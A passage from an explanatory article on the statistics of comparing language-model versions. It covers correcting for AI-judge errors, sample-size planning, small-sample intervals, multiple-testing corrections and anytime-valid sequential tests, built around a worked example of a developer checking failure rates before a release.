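*o* is the observed rate among *n* answers that only the judge scored, and *m*<sub>0</sub> and *m*<sub>1</sub> are the numbers of acceptable and failing answers that people labelled. Dividing by (*Se* − *FPR*)² makes the correction very unstable when the judge is poor.

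Suppose people label 200 further answers from the old version and find 12 failures. Correcting for the judge's errors raises the standard error of the old version's estimated failure rate from 1.37 points to 2.16, and the 95% interval runs from about 2% to 10%. Ignoring the judge would be better, because a failure rate computed from the 200 human labels alone has a standard error of 1.68 points. The correction uses those labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores the failure rate among them.

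Prediction-powered inference does use it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes it as a method that treats the judge's labels as an auxiliary signal without modelling the judge's reliability. The estimate is

*H* + *λ*(*M* − *M*<sub>sub</sub>)

where *H* is the failure rate that people found in the labelled subset, *M*<sub>sub</sub> is the judge's rate on the same subset and *M* is its rate on the remaining answers. With *λ* = 1, if people find 5% where the judge finds 7%, and the judge finds 8% elsewhere, the estimate is 5 + (8 − 7) = 6%. A refinement called PPI++ chooses *λ* to minimize the variance. When the judge is useless, *λ* falls to about zero and only the human labels count.

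For the example, the standard errors of the old version's rate are:

| Method, with 200 human labels | Judge scores 400 other answers | Judge scores unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 1.68 points | 1.68 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.16 points | 1.47 points |
| PPI++ | 1.33 points | 1.11 points |

PPI++ is the better choice here. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found it more efficient than Rogan–Gladen, according to Fiedler.

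The same method works for the difference between two versions. If people label both versions' answers to 100 of the 400 prompts, the standard error of the difference is 2.63 points with their labels alone and 2.15 with the judge's scores added. Adding more prompts that only the judge scores could not bring the standard error below about 2.0. Human labels on all 400 prompts would bring it down to 1.31.

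### Which answers people should label

The Rogan–Gladen correction is useful to a developer who releases often because she can label one set of answers and reuse the results for every new version, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. Lee and colleagues show that, under this condition, the corrected estimate stays unbiased even if the failure rate differs between the new answers and the labelled ones, whereas prediction-powered inference can become biased.

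But Fiedler found that judges' error rates can differ greatly between models. In the biology comparison, applying one set of error rates to both models moved the estimate from −12.7 points to −33.0, further from the true +4.8. With separate error rates for each model, the Rogan–Gladen interval ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ got the direction right but estimated +14.9, and its interval missed the true value. So the developer should label answers from both versions at each release. If the judge is much worse on one version, no formula will make the comparison reliable.

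She should also choose the answers at random. In a sample weighted towards difficult replies, Crayton found that only 67% of flagged replies to the neutral prompt were real cases, compared with 96% in a balanced sample. Difficult cases help reveal how a judge fails, but they give the wrong error rates for the whole test.

Correcting for the judge's errors with a small labelled set also leaves a wide interval. When Crayton corrected one comparison using 48 labelled replies per prompt, the interval ran from −15 to +20 points. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the judge recognizes 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. With that judge, getting the interval for a single score under 10 points wide takes about 200 human labels, even if the judge scores unlimited answers.

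### Testing against a fixed limit

A developer may also want to show that the new version's failure rate is below some limit, say 10%. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the limit into the failure rate the judge would report for a version exactly at that limit, which here is 3% + 0.87 × 10% = 11.7%. They then lower this threshold to allow for chance in both the judge's scores and its estimated error rates. If the judge scores 10,000 answers, and people label 500 others and find 30 failures, the threshold that limits false approvals to 5% is 10.1%. The judge would report a rate of about 8.2% for a version with a true failure rate of 6%, so that version would usually pass.

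If she knew the judge's error rates exactly, the threshold would be 11.2%. Feng and colleagues call the loss of power from not knowing them exactly the "oracle gap". They also derive a condition for when the judge is worth using. The judge in this example narrowly meets it, but if its false-positive rate were 5% instead of 3%, a test on the human labels alone would have more power.

In experiments, prediction-powered inference usually had more power than the researchers' own test. They still prefer to estimate the judge's error rates explicitly, because those rates help a developer choose a judge. Their guarantee against false approvals relies on a normal approximation, which they acknowledge may be poor when the labelled set is very small or failures are rare.

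### How many people should rate each answer

All these corrections treat human labels as correct, but people disagree too. Suppose each rater is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote of three raters is then wrong 2.8% of the time, and a majority vote of five is wrong 0.9% of the time. If the true failure rate is 6%, even the three-rater vote would produce nearly as many false positives as the AI judge in the example.

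The disagreement can be much larger on subjective questions. In one of Messing's datasets, nine people judged which country an answer favoured. Their average had a reliability of 0.85, meaning that 85% of its variance reflected real differences between answers and the rest was disagreement among raters. The standard formula for averaging ratings implies a reliability of only 0.39 for one rater, 0.65 for three and 0.76 for five.

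Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that for many common metrics even 5 to 10 responses per item, from each model and each team of human raters, are too few. They found that even the few existing datasets with several separate responses per item do not have enough. The number needed depends on the metric and on how much people disagree, so a developer could start by having several people rate a small random sample. If they mostly agree, she can spend the rest of her labelling budget on more prompts. If they often disagree, she should first check whether the rule is clear, because more raters will not settle what counts as breaking it.

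## How many test prompts are needed?

For her next comparison, the developer can choose the number of prompts instead of taking 400 as given. She needs enough to have a good chance of detecting a change she cares about. Suppose the smallest rise that would make her hold back a release is 3 points. She should base this figure on the harm such a rise would do, not on the 3-point rise she observed last time.

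### The sample-size formula

A test declares a change when the observed difference exceeds *z*<sub>*α*/2</sub> standard errors, where *α* is the accepted rate of false alarms. For a rate of 5%, this is 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, the observed one would fall short about half the time. To reduce the rate of missed changes, *β*, to 20%, the true difference has to be larger by another *z*<sub>*β*</sub> = 0.84 standard errors. The smallest difference *δ* that the test detects with 80% power, the minimum detectable difference, is therefore

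*δ* = (*z*<sub>*α*/2</sub> + *z*<sub>*β*</sub>) × SE = 2.80 × SE

If each version answers each of *n* prompts *K* times, the paired standard error satisfies

SE² = ( *ω*² + (*σ*<sub>*A*</sub>² + *σ*<sub>*B*</sub>²) / *K* ) / *n*

Here *ω*² is the variance of the true per-prompt differences, which measures how much the change in failure rate varies from one prompt to another. The other two terms are the versions' average prediction variances. Solving for *n* gives the formula that Miller recommends for planning:

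*n* = (*z*<sub>*α*/2</sub> + *z*<sub>*β*</sub>)² × ( *ω*² + (*σ*<sub>*A*</sub>² + *σ*<sub>*B*</sub>²) / *K* ) / *δ*²

With one answer per prompt, the developer doesn't need the three variances separately, because they add up to the variance of the observed differences. Each difference is 1 or −1 on a discordant prompt and 0 elsewhere, so its average square is the share of discordant prompts, *D*, and its variance is *D* − *δ*². In her data *D* is 7%, which gives 0.07 − 0.03² = 0.0691 and

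*n* = 2.80² × 0.0691 / 0.03² ≈ 603

She therefore needs 603 unrelated prompts. If she again writes ten paraphrases of each scenario, the design effect of 1.9 raises the number to about 1,145, or 115 scenarios. By the same formula, her existing test, with 40 scenarios of ten paraphrases each, has a minimum detectable difference of 5.1 points and would detect a true rise of 3 points only 38% of the time. With 400 unrelated prompts, the minimum detectable difference would be 3.7 points.

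The table gives the number of unrelated prompts, to the nearest ten, for 80% power and a 5% rate of false alarms.

| True difference | 5% discordant | 10% discordant | 20% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,920 | 7,840 | 15,690 |
| 2 points | 970 | 1,950 | 3,920 |
| 3 points | 430 | 860 | 1,740 |
| 5 points | 150 | 310 | 620 |
| 10 points | impossible | 70 | 150 |

Versions that disagree on only 5% of prompts cannot differ by 10 percentage points. Detecting a difference one third as large takes about nine times as many prompts. If the versions disagree twice as often, detecting a difference of the same size takes about twice as many prompts.

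Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, checked the formula on recorded scores from three pairs of open models whose accuracies differed by 6 to 10 points. McNemar's test detected the difference in 80 to 83% of samples of the recommended size drawn from these scores. In separate simulations with 500 questions, the exact version of the test had about 3 percentage points less power than the ordinary one, so a developer using it will need some extra prompts.

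She can also change the error rates. Raising the power from 80% to 95% takes about 1,000 unrelated prompts instead of 603. But if she accepts false alarms 10% of the time, about 660 prompts give her 90% power, which may be the better choice for a developer checking for harm.

### Estimating the numbers in advance

The formula uses the share of discordant prompts, which the developer has to estimate before testing the new version. She can get a rough estimate from two runs of the old version, which disagreed on 5.5% of the prompts. If the new version behaves the same way but also fails on another 3% of prompts that used to be safe, about 8.5% will be discordant, and she will need about 730 prompts.

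The share of discordant prompts is uncertain even when it is measured on real data. If 28 of 400 prompts are discordant, the 95% interval for the share is 4.9% to 9.9%, so the required test size could be anywhere from 420 to 860 prompts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises estimating the required size from a pilot and then adding a margin, and this range shows how large that margin may need to be.

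To estimate prediction noise separately, a developer needs repeated answers to only some of her prompts. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, took one answer to each of 880 programming tasks and a second answer to a random 220 of them. They used the disagreements between the two answers to compute a confidence interval for one model's average score over a fixed set of planned runs. In 15 of 16 cases, this interval was narrower on average than one computed from the same number of answers (1,100) spread at random over those runs. The median reduction in width was 31%. The method estimates a single score on fixed tasks, so it doesn't give the number of prompts needed for a comparison, but she could use the same design for her pilot.

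Developers can also use earlier results to predict how much precision they lose by using related prompts. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used ten past submissions to SWE-bench Verified to predict how much other submissions' scores would vary on tests of 40 tasks from a few repositories (collections of code). For two, four or eight repositories, the predictions were within 3% of the typical result. Forty tasks from two repositories gave about as much precision as 26 tasks drawn at random. To compare versions, a developer would have to make the same calculation with the differences between their scores, which may be correlated quite differently from the scores themselves.

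### More prompts or more answers?

Suppose the developer can afford a fixed number of answers from each version, *nK*. The variance of the difference is then

( *Kω*² + *σ*<sub>*A*</sub>² + *σ*<sub>*B*</sub>² ) / (*nK*)

Prediction noise depends only on the total number of answers, however she divides them. Data noise grows with *K*, because more answers per prompt leave her with fewer prompts. If new prompts take no effort to write, she should ask each one once. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) reaches a similar result for repeated calls to an AI judge. With a fixed number of calls, judging more items reduces the variance between items, while repeating calls reduces only one part of the judge's noise.

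In one of Miller's two examples, the scores contain no prediction noise, and detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 questions. He concludes that new test sets should contain at least 1,000. In the other example, the test has only 198 questions and the models answer with considerable randomness. Taking ten answers per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

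Both examples use *ω*² = 1/9, repeating an error in Miller's calculation of how much pairing reduces variance. His assumptions imply 1/12, and with that value the first example needs 727 questions, and the minimum detectable difference in the second falls from 12.9 points to 6.8.

Ten answers to each of 198 questions make 1,980 answers per model. About 700 questions, each answered once, would also bring the minimum detectable difference down to 6.8 points. Whether repeating questions pays therefore depends on the costs. If writing a prompt costs *c* and collecting one answer from each version costs *a*, the total cost is *n*(*c* + *aK*), and the most economical number of answers is

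*K* = √( (*c* / *a*) × (*σ*<sub>*A*</sub>² + *σ*<sub>*B*</sub>²) / *ω*² )

In Miller's second example, the ratio of the variances is 4, so ten answers per question would be the right number if writing a question cost as much as generating 25 pairs of answers. This condition is easily met when an expert writes the questions and the answers are short, but not when the model has to run for an hour to produce each answer.

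In the running example, prediction noise may account for nearly all the noise in the difference between versions. If it does, and the prompts are unrelated, 155 prompts with four answers each would do about as well as 603 prompts with one. The developer shouldn't rely on this without a proper pilot, though, because her estimate of *ω*² is a small difference between two uncertain numbers.

Extra answers help much less if she keeps her 40 scenarios. With a correlation of 0.1 between the differences within a scenario, the minimum detectable difference is still 3.7 points even with unlimited answers and paraphrases. She needs at least 61 scenarios to detect a 3-point rise, however often she repeats each one.

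*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) describes a plan that overlooked this limit. The original power calculation for its 36 editing tasks counted pairs of runs rather than tasks, so it called for repeating the same tasks. With 13 runs per task, the design effect for the paired differences was between 2.4 and 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome. For one model, a change in wording had an observed effect of 27.6 points, but the minimum detectable difference was 34.9. The paper reports such effects as estimates rather than findings.

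Calculations for agents often leave out data noise. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs of the whole test per agent for 80% power and 15 for 95%. These numbers come from the variation between runs on the same 500 problems, so they apply only to comparisons on those problems.

### A calculator mistake that halves the number

Developers usually get a sample size from software instead of working through the formula, and Kotawala describes how this can give the wrong number. Suppose two models have accuracies of 65% and 60%, and their scores on the same question have a correlation of 0.3. The correct number of questions is 1,028, but according to Kotawala, the standard textbook formula and two widely used programs, G\*Power and R's pwr package, give 736 for these accuracies. A user who knows that pairing reduces the variance then multiplies 736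 by 1 − 0.3 and gets 515, about half the correct number.

The multiplication is valid when the starting figure includes the variance of both models' scores, but 736 includes the variance of only one. With half the necessary questions, a test planned for 80% power has only 51% and would miss the difference about half the time.

There is reason to check Kotawala's account of the programs, because two models answering separate sets of questions would need about 1,470 questions each. A program that really gave 736 per model would be wrong for unpaired comparisons too. The developer can enter 65% and 60% into her own calculator. She can multiply an answer of about 1,470 by 0.7, but she has to double an answer of 736 first. In the running example, skipping the doubling would give fewer than 300 prompts instead of 603.

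Kotawala also describes Miller's formula as one for unpaired comparisons, which it isn't. Miller writes that he assumes a paired analysis, and he defines *ω*² as

*ω*² = Var(*x*<sub>*A*</sub>) + Var(*x*<sub>*B*</sub>) − 2 Cov(*x*<sub>*A*</sub>, *x*<sub>*B*</sub>)

The last term is the reduction due to pairing. For pass-or-fail scores and one answer per question, the two authors' formulas give the same number. The quick calculation in *evalci*, however, is unpaired and would give about 1,200 prompts in the running example. To account for the correlation between models, its users must run a simulation instead.

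### Test sets with fewer than a few hundred prompts

All these formulas assume that an average over many prompts roughly follows a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that developers should not rely on this assumption with fewer than a few hundred prompts. They note that such small sets are becoming more common because realistic tests of advanced abilities are expensive to build.

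One set of simulations used tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for models whose true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, partly because the standard error is calculated from the observed rate. If a version's true failure rate is low and it happens to fail even less often in the test, the standard error is too small. If it never fails, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width.

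Bowyer and colleagues compare several alternatives. The Wilson interval includes every candidate rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated as if the candidate rate were true. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval uses binomial probabilities instead of the normal distribution. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time but is usually wider than necessary. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each rate was before the test. If all rates were equally plausible, the rate after *S* failures in *N* prompts follows a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *N* − *S*) distribution, and the interval covers the middle 95% of that distribution.

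For 6 failures in 100 prompts, the four methods give:

| Method | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 1.3% to 10.7% |
| Wilson | 2.8% to 12.5% |
| Exact | 2.2% to 12.6% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally plausible | 2.8% to 12.5% |

The normal interval is too low at both ends. This error is dangerous for a developer checking for harm, because it understates the worst plausible failure rate. The problem is smaller with 24 failures in 400 prompts, where the Wilson interval runs from 4.1% to 8.8% and the normal interval runs from 3.7% to 8.3%.

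Bowyer and colleagues found that normal intervals for the difference between two models also failed on small sets, even with the paired formula. They recommend a Bayesian model that estimates both success rates and the correlation together and directly gives the probability that one version is better. A simple calculation of this kind for the running example assumes that every split of the discordant prompts was equally plausible beforehand. The observed split of 20 to 8 then makes it 98.8% probable that the new version fails more often. This is not the probability that something changed, because the prior rules out exactly equal failure rates.

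Wang accepts that the normal approximation works badly on small sets but replies that with 100 questions the errors are significant only in the tails. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the approximation works with thousands of questions, and they deny that it always fails below some fixed number. A 95% interval that misses the true value 7.5% of the time will seldom change a decision about a single behaviour. The error matters more when the developer uses a much stricter threshold, because that threshold lies further out in the tails.

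For a paired test, the number of discordant prompts is a better guide to whether the set is large enough than the total number of prompts. The developer had 400 prompts, but only 28 were discordant, which is why the normal approximation and the exact test gave her noticeably different p-values. In Kotawala's simulations, with 500 questions and accuracies between 50% and 90%, every version of the paired test he tried had a false-alarm rate within 1.1 percentage points of 5%. Two model versions that both rarely fail would produce far fewer discordant prompts than those simulations did. Bowyer and colleagues point out that the safer methods are no harder to apply and no worse on large sets, so checking whether a particular set is large enough has little benefit.

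### Why significant results from small tests are exaggerated

A test with low power usually misses a real change, and when it does detect one, the estimate is usually too large. With 400 unrelated prompts and a standard error of 1.31 points, the developer will declare a rise only if she observes a rise of at least 2.6 points. If the true rise is 1 point, every significant estimate of it will be at least 2.6 times the true value.

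The average of the significant estimates follows from the normal distribution. If the true rise is *δ*, the rises that exceed the threshold average

*δ* + SE × *φ*(*t*) / (1 − Φ(*t*)), with *t* = 1.96 − *δ*/SE

where *φ* is the height of the standard normal curve at *t* and Φ is the area to the left of it. For the running example, keeping the standard error at 1.31 points, this gives:

| True rise | Power with 400 prompts | Average significant rise | Exaggeration |
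|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 12% | 3.2 points | 3.2 times |
| 2 points | 33% | 3.4 points | 1.7 times |
| 3 points | 63% | 3.8 points | 1.3 times |
| 5 points | 97% | 5.1 points | 1.0 times |

Among significant results, the average measured rise is about the same whether the true rise is 1 point or 3. A true rise of 1 point could therefore have produced the 3-point rise that the developer found significant in the paired analysis, since that is about what it would measure, on average, when it reached significance. A true rise of 3 points would reach significance five times as often. But if small changes are common and large ones rare, she should expect the true rise to be smaller than the one she measured.

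The exaggeration comes from looking only at results that passed the significance threshold. If the developer reported every comparison, the estimates would be right on average. But teams tend to report mainly the significant results, because those are the ones they meet to discuss and remember.

This can also make a useless fix look effective. Suppose the true rise is 1 point, but she observes 3 and rewrites the rule in response. On fresh prompts, the measured rise will probably be closer to 1 point even if the rewrite did nothing. To find out whether the rewrite helped, she also has to run the new version with its original rule on the fresh prompts.

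She should not use the exaggerated estimate to plan the follow-up either. A test of 603 prompts, sized to detect a 3-point rise, would detect a true 1-point rise only about 15% of the time. If a 1-point rise would matter to her, the follow-up needs several thousand prompts.

### Power after the result is known

Once a test is finished, it is tempting to put the observed difference into the power formula and report the power that the test "had". For a two-sided test at the 5% level, this observed power is almost exactly

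Φ( |*z*| − 1.96 )

Observed power depends only on the z-score, so it adds no information to the p-value. A result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 always has an observed power of about 50%, and every insignificant result has less. A developer who explains an insignificant change by saying that her test had low observed power is only repeating that the change wasn't significant. It is worse to argue that an insignificant result with fairly high observed power is good evidence of no change, because the insignificant results with the highest observed power have the lowest p-values.

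Observed power is also very imprecise. The developer's 3-point rise gives an observed power of 63%, but her 95% interval for the true rise runs from 0.4 to 5.6 points, which corresponds to power from 6% to 99%. Power is useful when she computes it for a difference she chose for reasons other than the observed result, such as the smallest rise that would stop a release.

Kotawala proposes a different summary of a finished comparison, the resolution ratio:

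*q* = *N* / *N*\*

*N* is the number of prompts in the test, and *N*\* is the number that the sample-size formula requires for a difference as large as the observed one. He calls a difference resolved if the ratio *q* = *N*/*N*\* is at least 1. In the running example, *q* is 400/603 = 0.66 for unrelated prompts and 400/1,145 = 0.35 with the paraphrases.

One of his examples compares two open models, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, on the 10,042 questions of the HellaSwag benchmark. Their accuracies differed by 0.46 points, which is barely significant under the ordinary McNemar test (p = 0.049) and not significant under the exact test (p = 0.054). A benchmark meant to detect a gap of that size reliably would need about twice as many questions.

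Kotawala acknowledges that, for a single comparison, *q* contains no more information than the p-value. It equals (*z*/2.80)², so requiring *q* to be at least 1 means requiring a p-value of about 0.005 or less. He cites Hoenig and Heisey, who argued in 2001 against computing power from the observed effect, and says he does not use *q* to argue that a ranking is true or false. Still, *q* is calculated from the observed difference, so noise in that difference also affects *q*. If a test has 80% power for the true difference, *q* will fall below 1 about half the time, and the developer could wrongly conclude that her test was too small. She avoids this by computing *N*\* from the 3-point difference she chose in advance.

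## What happens when many behaviours are checked at every release?

A developer usually checks more than one behaviour before a release. Suppose she tests 200, from flattery to disclosing private data, each on its own set of 603 prompts, which is enough to detect a 3-point rise with 80% power. If nothing has changed and each test has a 5% false alarm rate, she should expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%.

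Scoring several behaviours on the same answers would leave the expected number of false alarms at 10, but they would cluster in some releases, so one release might have two and the next thirty.

### How many of the alarms are false

Now suppose 10 of the 200 behaviours really have changed. The other 190 still produce 190 × 0.05 = 9.5 false alarms on average, and the number of real changes she detects depends on the power of her tests.

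| Behaviours that changed | Power | Real changes detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 3 | 9.5 | 76% |
| 10 | 80% | 8 | 9.5 | 54% |
| 50 | 80% | 40 | 7.5 | 16% |

The share of alarms that are false can therefore differ from the 5% threshold, because it also depends on how many behaviours changed, which she doesn't know. More prompts lower this share only up to a point, because they don't reduce the number of false alarms. With 10 real changes, 49% of the alarms would be false even with perfect power.

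### Three corrections

Suppose she tests ten behaviours and sorts them by p-value, smallest first. The table shows the first six, with the limit for each under three common corrections. The other four p-values are all above 0.2.

| Behaviour | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| Needless refusals | 0.0052 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
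| Invented sources | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| Overlong answers | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| Rule-breaking | 0.036 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| Wrong language | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |

Without a correction, she would declare the first five changed. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so she would declare only flattery changed. The correction keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false alarm across the whole set, at or below 5%, even if the tests are related.

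Holm's method gives the same guarantee but is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. Flattery and needless refusals pass, and invented sources fails. The limits can rise because, if flattery really has changed, only nine behaviours could still give a false alarm. Holm's method never finds fewer changes than Bonferroni, so Bonferroni's main advantage is simplicity.

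Software often reports Holm-adjusted p-values instead of limits. It multiplies each p-value by the number of tests remaining, which turns the 0.036 for rule-breaking into 0.22. An adjusted value cannot be lower than the one before it, so different results can have the same value. When *evalci* compared nine models' published scores, gaps of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points all had an adjusted p-value of 0.065.

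The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the *i*-th smallest of *m* p-values with 0.05 × *i*/*m*. It finds the last one that passes and declares that behaviour and every one above it changed. Overlong answers passes, so the method declares four changes, including invented sources, which missed its own limit. It controls the false discovery rate, which *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) defines as

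FDR = E[ false discoveries / total discoveries ]

On average, then, at most 5% of the changes the method declares are false. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applied the method to all 166 of its tests and found 77 changes. The method does not identify which of the 77, if any, are false. The guarantee also requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a certain way, which is plausible, according to the paper, for tests that share prompts and a base model.

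The developer has to decide on the list of tests before she sees the results. If she tests 200 behaviours and corrects only for the ten most interesting, none of these guarantees holds.

### What the corrections cost

Over 200 tests, Bonferroni lowers the limit to 0.00025, and a result needs a z-score of 3.66 instead of 1.96. The required number of prompts grows by a factor of

(3.66 + 0.84)² / (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 2.6

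The developer would need about 1,560 prompts per behaviour instead of 603. The cost rises slowly with the number of tests: Kotawala calculates a factor of 2.11 for 40 comparisons. If she stays with 603 prompts, her power falls from 80% to about 20%. With 10 of the 200 behaviours up by 3 points, she could expect roughly these results:

| Method | Real changes found, out of 10 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
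| No correction | 8 | 9.5 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 20% | 5 | 1.3 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% | 3 | 0.1 |
| Bonferroni | 2 | 0.05 |

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found in simulations that the choice of correction also made little difference. Power was 21% with Bonferroni, 22% with Holm and 26% with Benjamini–Hochberg.

The choice of correction can decide a borderline result. *ProactBench* (2026) correlated scores on several benchmarks across 16 models. For one of its measures, three of six correlations remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, but none did after Holm. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) planted effects in artificial data. Benjamini–Hochberg found more of them than Bonferroni did, but a much smaller share of the effects it flagged were real.

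### Testing whether anything got worse

When the developer only needs to know whether *anything* got worse, she can combine all the tests into one p-value. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to do this with McNemar's test, which compares the number of prompts that only the old version passes with the number that only the new version passes.

The pooled test adds up the discordant prompts from all behaviours and runs the test once. Suppose each of ten behaviours has 28 discordant prompts, 17 that only the new version fails and 11 that only the old version fails. Each behaviour alone has a z-score of 1.1, but the pooled totals of 170 and 110 give a z-score of 3.6.

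The largest-drop test calculates a z-score for each task and keeps the highest. A computer then simulates many rounds, flipping a fair coin to set the direction of each discordant prompt, and keeps the highest z-score from each round. The p-value is the share of rounds whose highest z-score is at least as high as the real one. Because the test also uses the worst task in each simulated round, the p-value accounts for the developer's choice of the worst task in the real data.

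Fisher's method combines the separate p-values of *T* independent tasks into

χ² = −2 ( ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>*T*</sub> )

and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with 2*T* degrees of freedom. Several fairly small p-values can add up to a significant result.

Kübler and colleagues simulated up to 20 tasks to see which pattern of change each method detects best. When every task got slightly worse, with 52% of the changed answers going from right to wrong, the pooled test had the most power. When one task got clearly worse (58%) and the others stayed the same, the largest-drop test did best. Fisher's method had power between the two in both cases.

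In one of their real comparisons, the researchers stored the small Llama model's weights in an 8-bit integer format, and the methods gave very different p-values: 0.21 for the pooled test, 0.014 for the largest drop and 0.013 for Fisher's method. On GPQA, 17 answers went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. On MuSR, a reasoning test, the counts were 10 and 3. But on the much larger MMLU-Pro, 163 answers improved and 138 got worse, which hid the losses on GPQA and MuSR in the pooled total. Those losses may be due to chance, since the researchers tested 17 changes to various models, and the smallest of 17 p-values will often be around 0.01 or 0.02 even if none of the changes did harm.

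Flagging a model when any of the three results is significant, as they do, could raise the false-alarm rate to as much as 15%. Dividing the significance threshold by three would bring the rate back to 5%. When the list mixes different behaviours, the pooled test could also miss a rise in privacy violations if a large fall in flattery cancels it out.

### Testing every night

False alarms also accumulate when developers repeat tests over time. If a team tests an unchanged model every night on fresh prompts at the 5% significance level, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 nights is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

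A less obvious mistake is to add prompts to a single comparison until the result becomes significant. If the developer checks the p-value at equally spaced points and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05, the false-alarm rate is about 14% with 5 checks, 19% with 10 and 25% with 20. With no limit on the number of checks, she is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

Monitoring tools can have the same problem. *Who Drifted* (2026) ran an existing monitoring procedure on streams of scores in which nothing changed, and the procedure raised a false alarm on 75% of them. To tell whether the AI judge has changed rather than the product, the paper's method regularly has the current judge rescore a fixed set of answers that people have labelled. Those answers never change, so any drift in their scores must come from the judge.

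Frequent releases can hide real changes too. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a process in which each accepted version becomes the reference for the next. Suppose five successive releases each raise the rate of rule-breaking by 1 point. With 400 unrelated prompts, each comparison has only a 12% chance of detecting the rise, so the developer will miss all five about half the time. The fifth release differs from the original version by 5 points, and comparing those two directly would detect the change 97% of the time. The developer should therefore keep an old version as a fixed reference.

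### A test that allows repeated checks

An anytime-valid test keeps its false-alarm rate below 5% no matter how often the developer checks the results or when she stops. She can build such a test as a series of bets.

She starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on each discordant prompt as it arrives. She suspects that the new version is worse and accounts for 70% of the discordant failures, so she uses the likelihood ratio, the probability of each outcome under her suspicion divided by its probability if nothing changed (0.5, as in McNemar's test):

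- If only the new version fails, she multiplies her money by 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4.
- If only the old version fails, she multiplies it by 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

If nothing has changed, the bet is fair, because the average of 1.4 and 0.6 is 1. A player who makes only fair bets and cannot go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20 (Ville's inequality). She can therefore stop and declare a change the first time she reaches $20.

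With 20 new failures and 8 old ones, she has 1.4²⁰ × 0.6⁸ ≈ $14. That is less than the $20 she needs, although the ordinary one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.018. If new and old failures kept arriving in the same proportion, she would pass $20 after about 32 discordant prompts, or 450 prompts in all. The calculation assumes that the prompts are unrelated, because ten paraphrases of one scenario would make the outcomes of later bets predictable from earlier ones.

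Statisticians call her money an e-value, which *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) defines as a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 if nothing has changed. The average of two e-values is also an e-value, so she could split her dollar between a bet that the new version is worse and a bet that it is better. She would then have only $7 instead of $14. The idea is old. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that the likelihood-ratio bet is equivalent to the statistician Abraham Wald's sequential test without the rule that lets a tester stop and accept that nothing changed.

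Kotawala measured how many extra prompts a sequential test needs, using one that spreads its bets over 98 possible splits of the discordant prompts. In simulations based on two pairs of models, it needed on average 1.84 to 2.32 times as many prompts as a fixed-size test planned for 80% power. These ratios overstate the difference between the methods, because the sequential test detected the difference between models in 97 to 100% of runs, and a fixed-size test would need about 1.9 times as many prompts to raise its power from 80% to 97%. But a developer who can't add prompts does lose power by using the stricter threshold. For a test with 12,032 questions, Kotawala calculates that this threshold requires 2.15 times as many questions for the same power.

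A test that runs indefinitely will also detect differences too small to matter. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) presents a betting-based test that compares a changed model with its baseline and ignores differences smaller than a tolerance the user sets.

Anytime-valid tests still need a correction for the number of behaviours tested. For leaderboards, *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) limits the probability of ever reporting a false lead across all pairs of models and all updates. For monitoring after release, *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends change-point detection, which balances the risk of false alarms against the delay in detecting a real change.

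### Searching for changes nobody listed

Even a list of 200 behaviours covers only what somebody thought to check. A developer could ask a language model to read answers from both versions and describe how they differ. But so many descriptions are possible that the model can easily find one that fits a chance pattern. Testing that description on the same answers would seem to confirm it.

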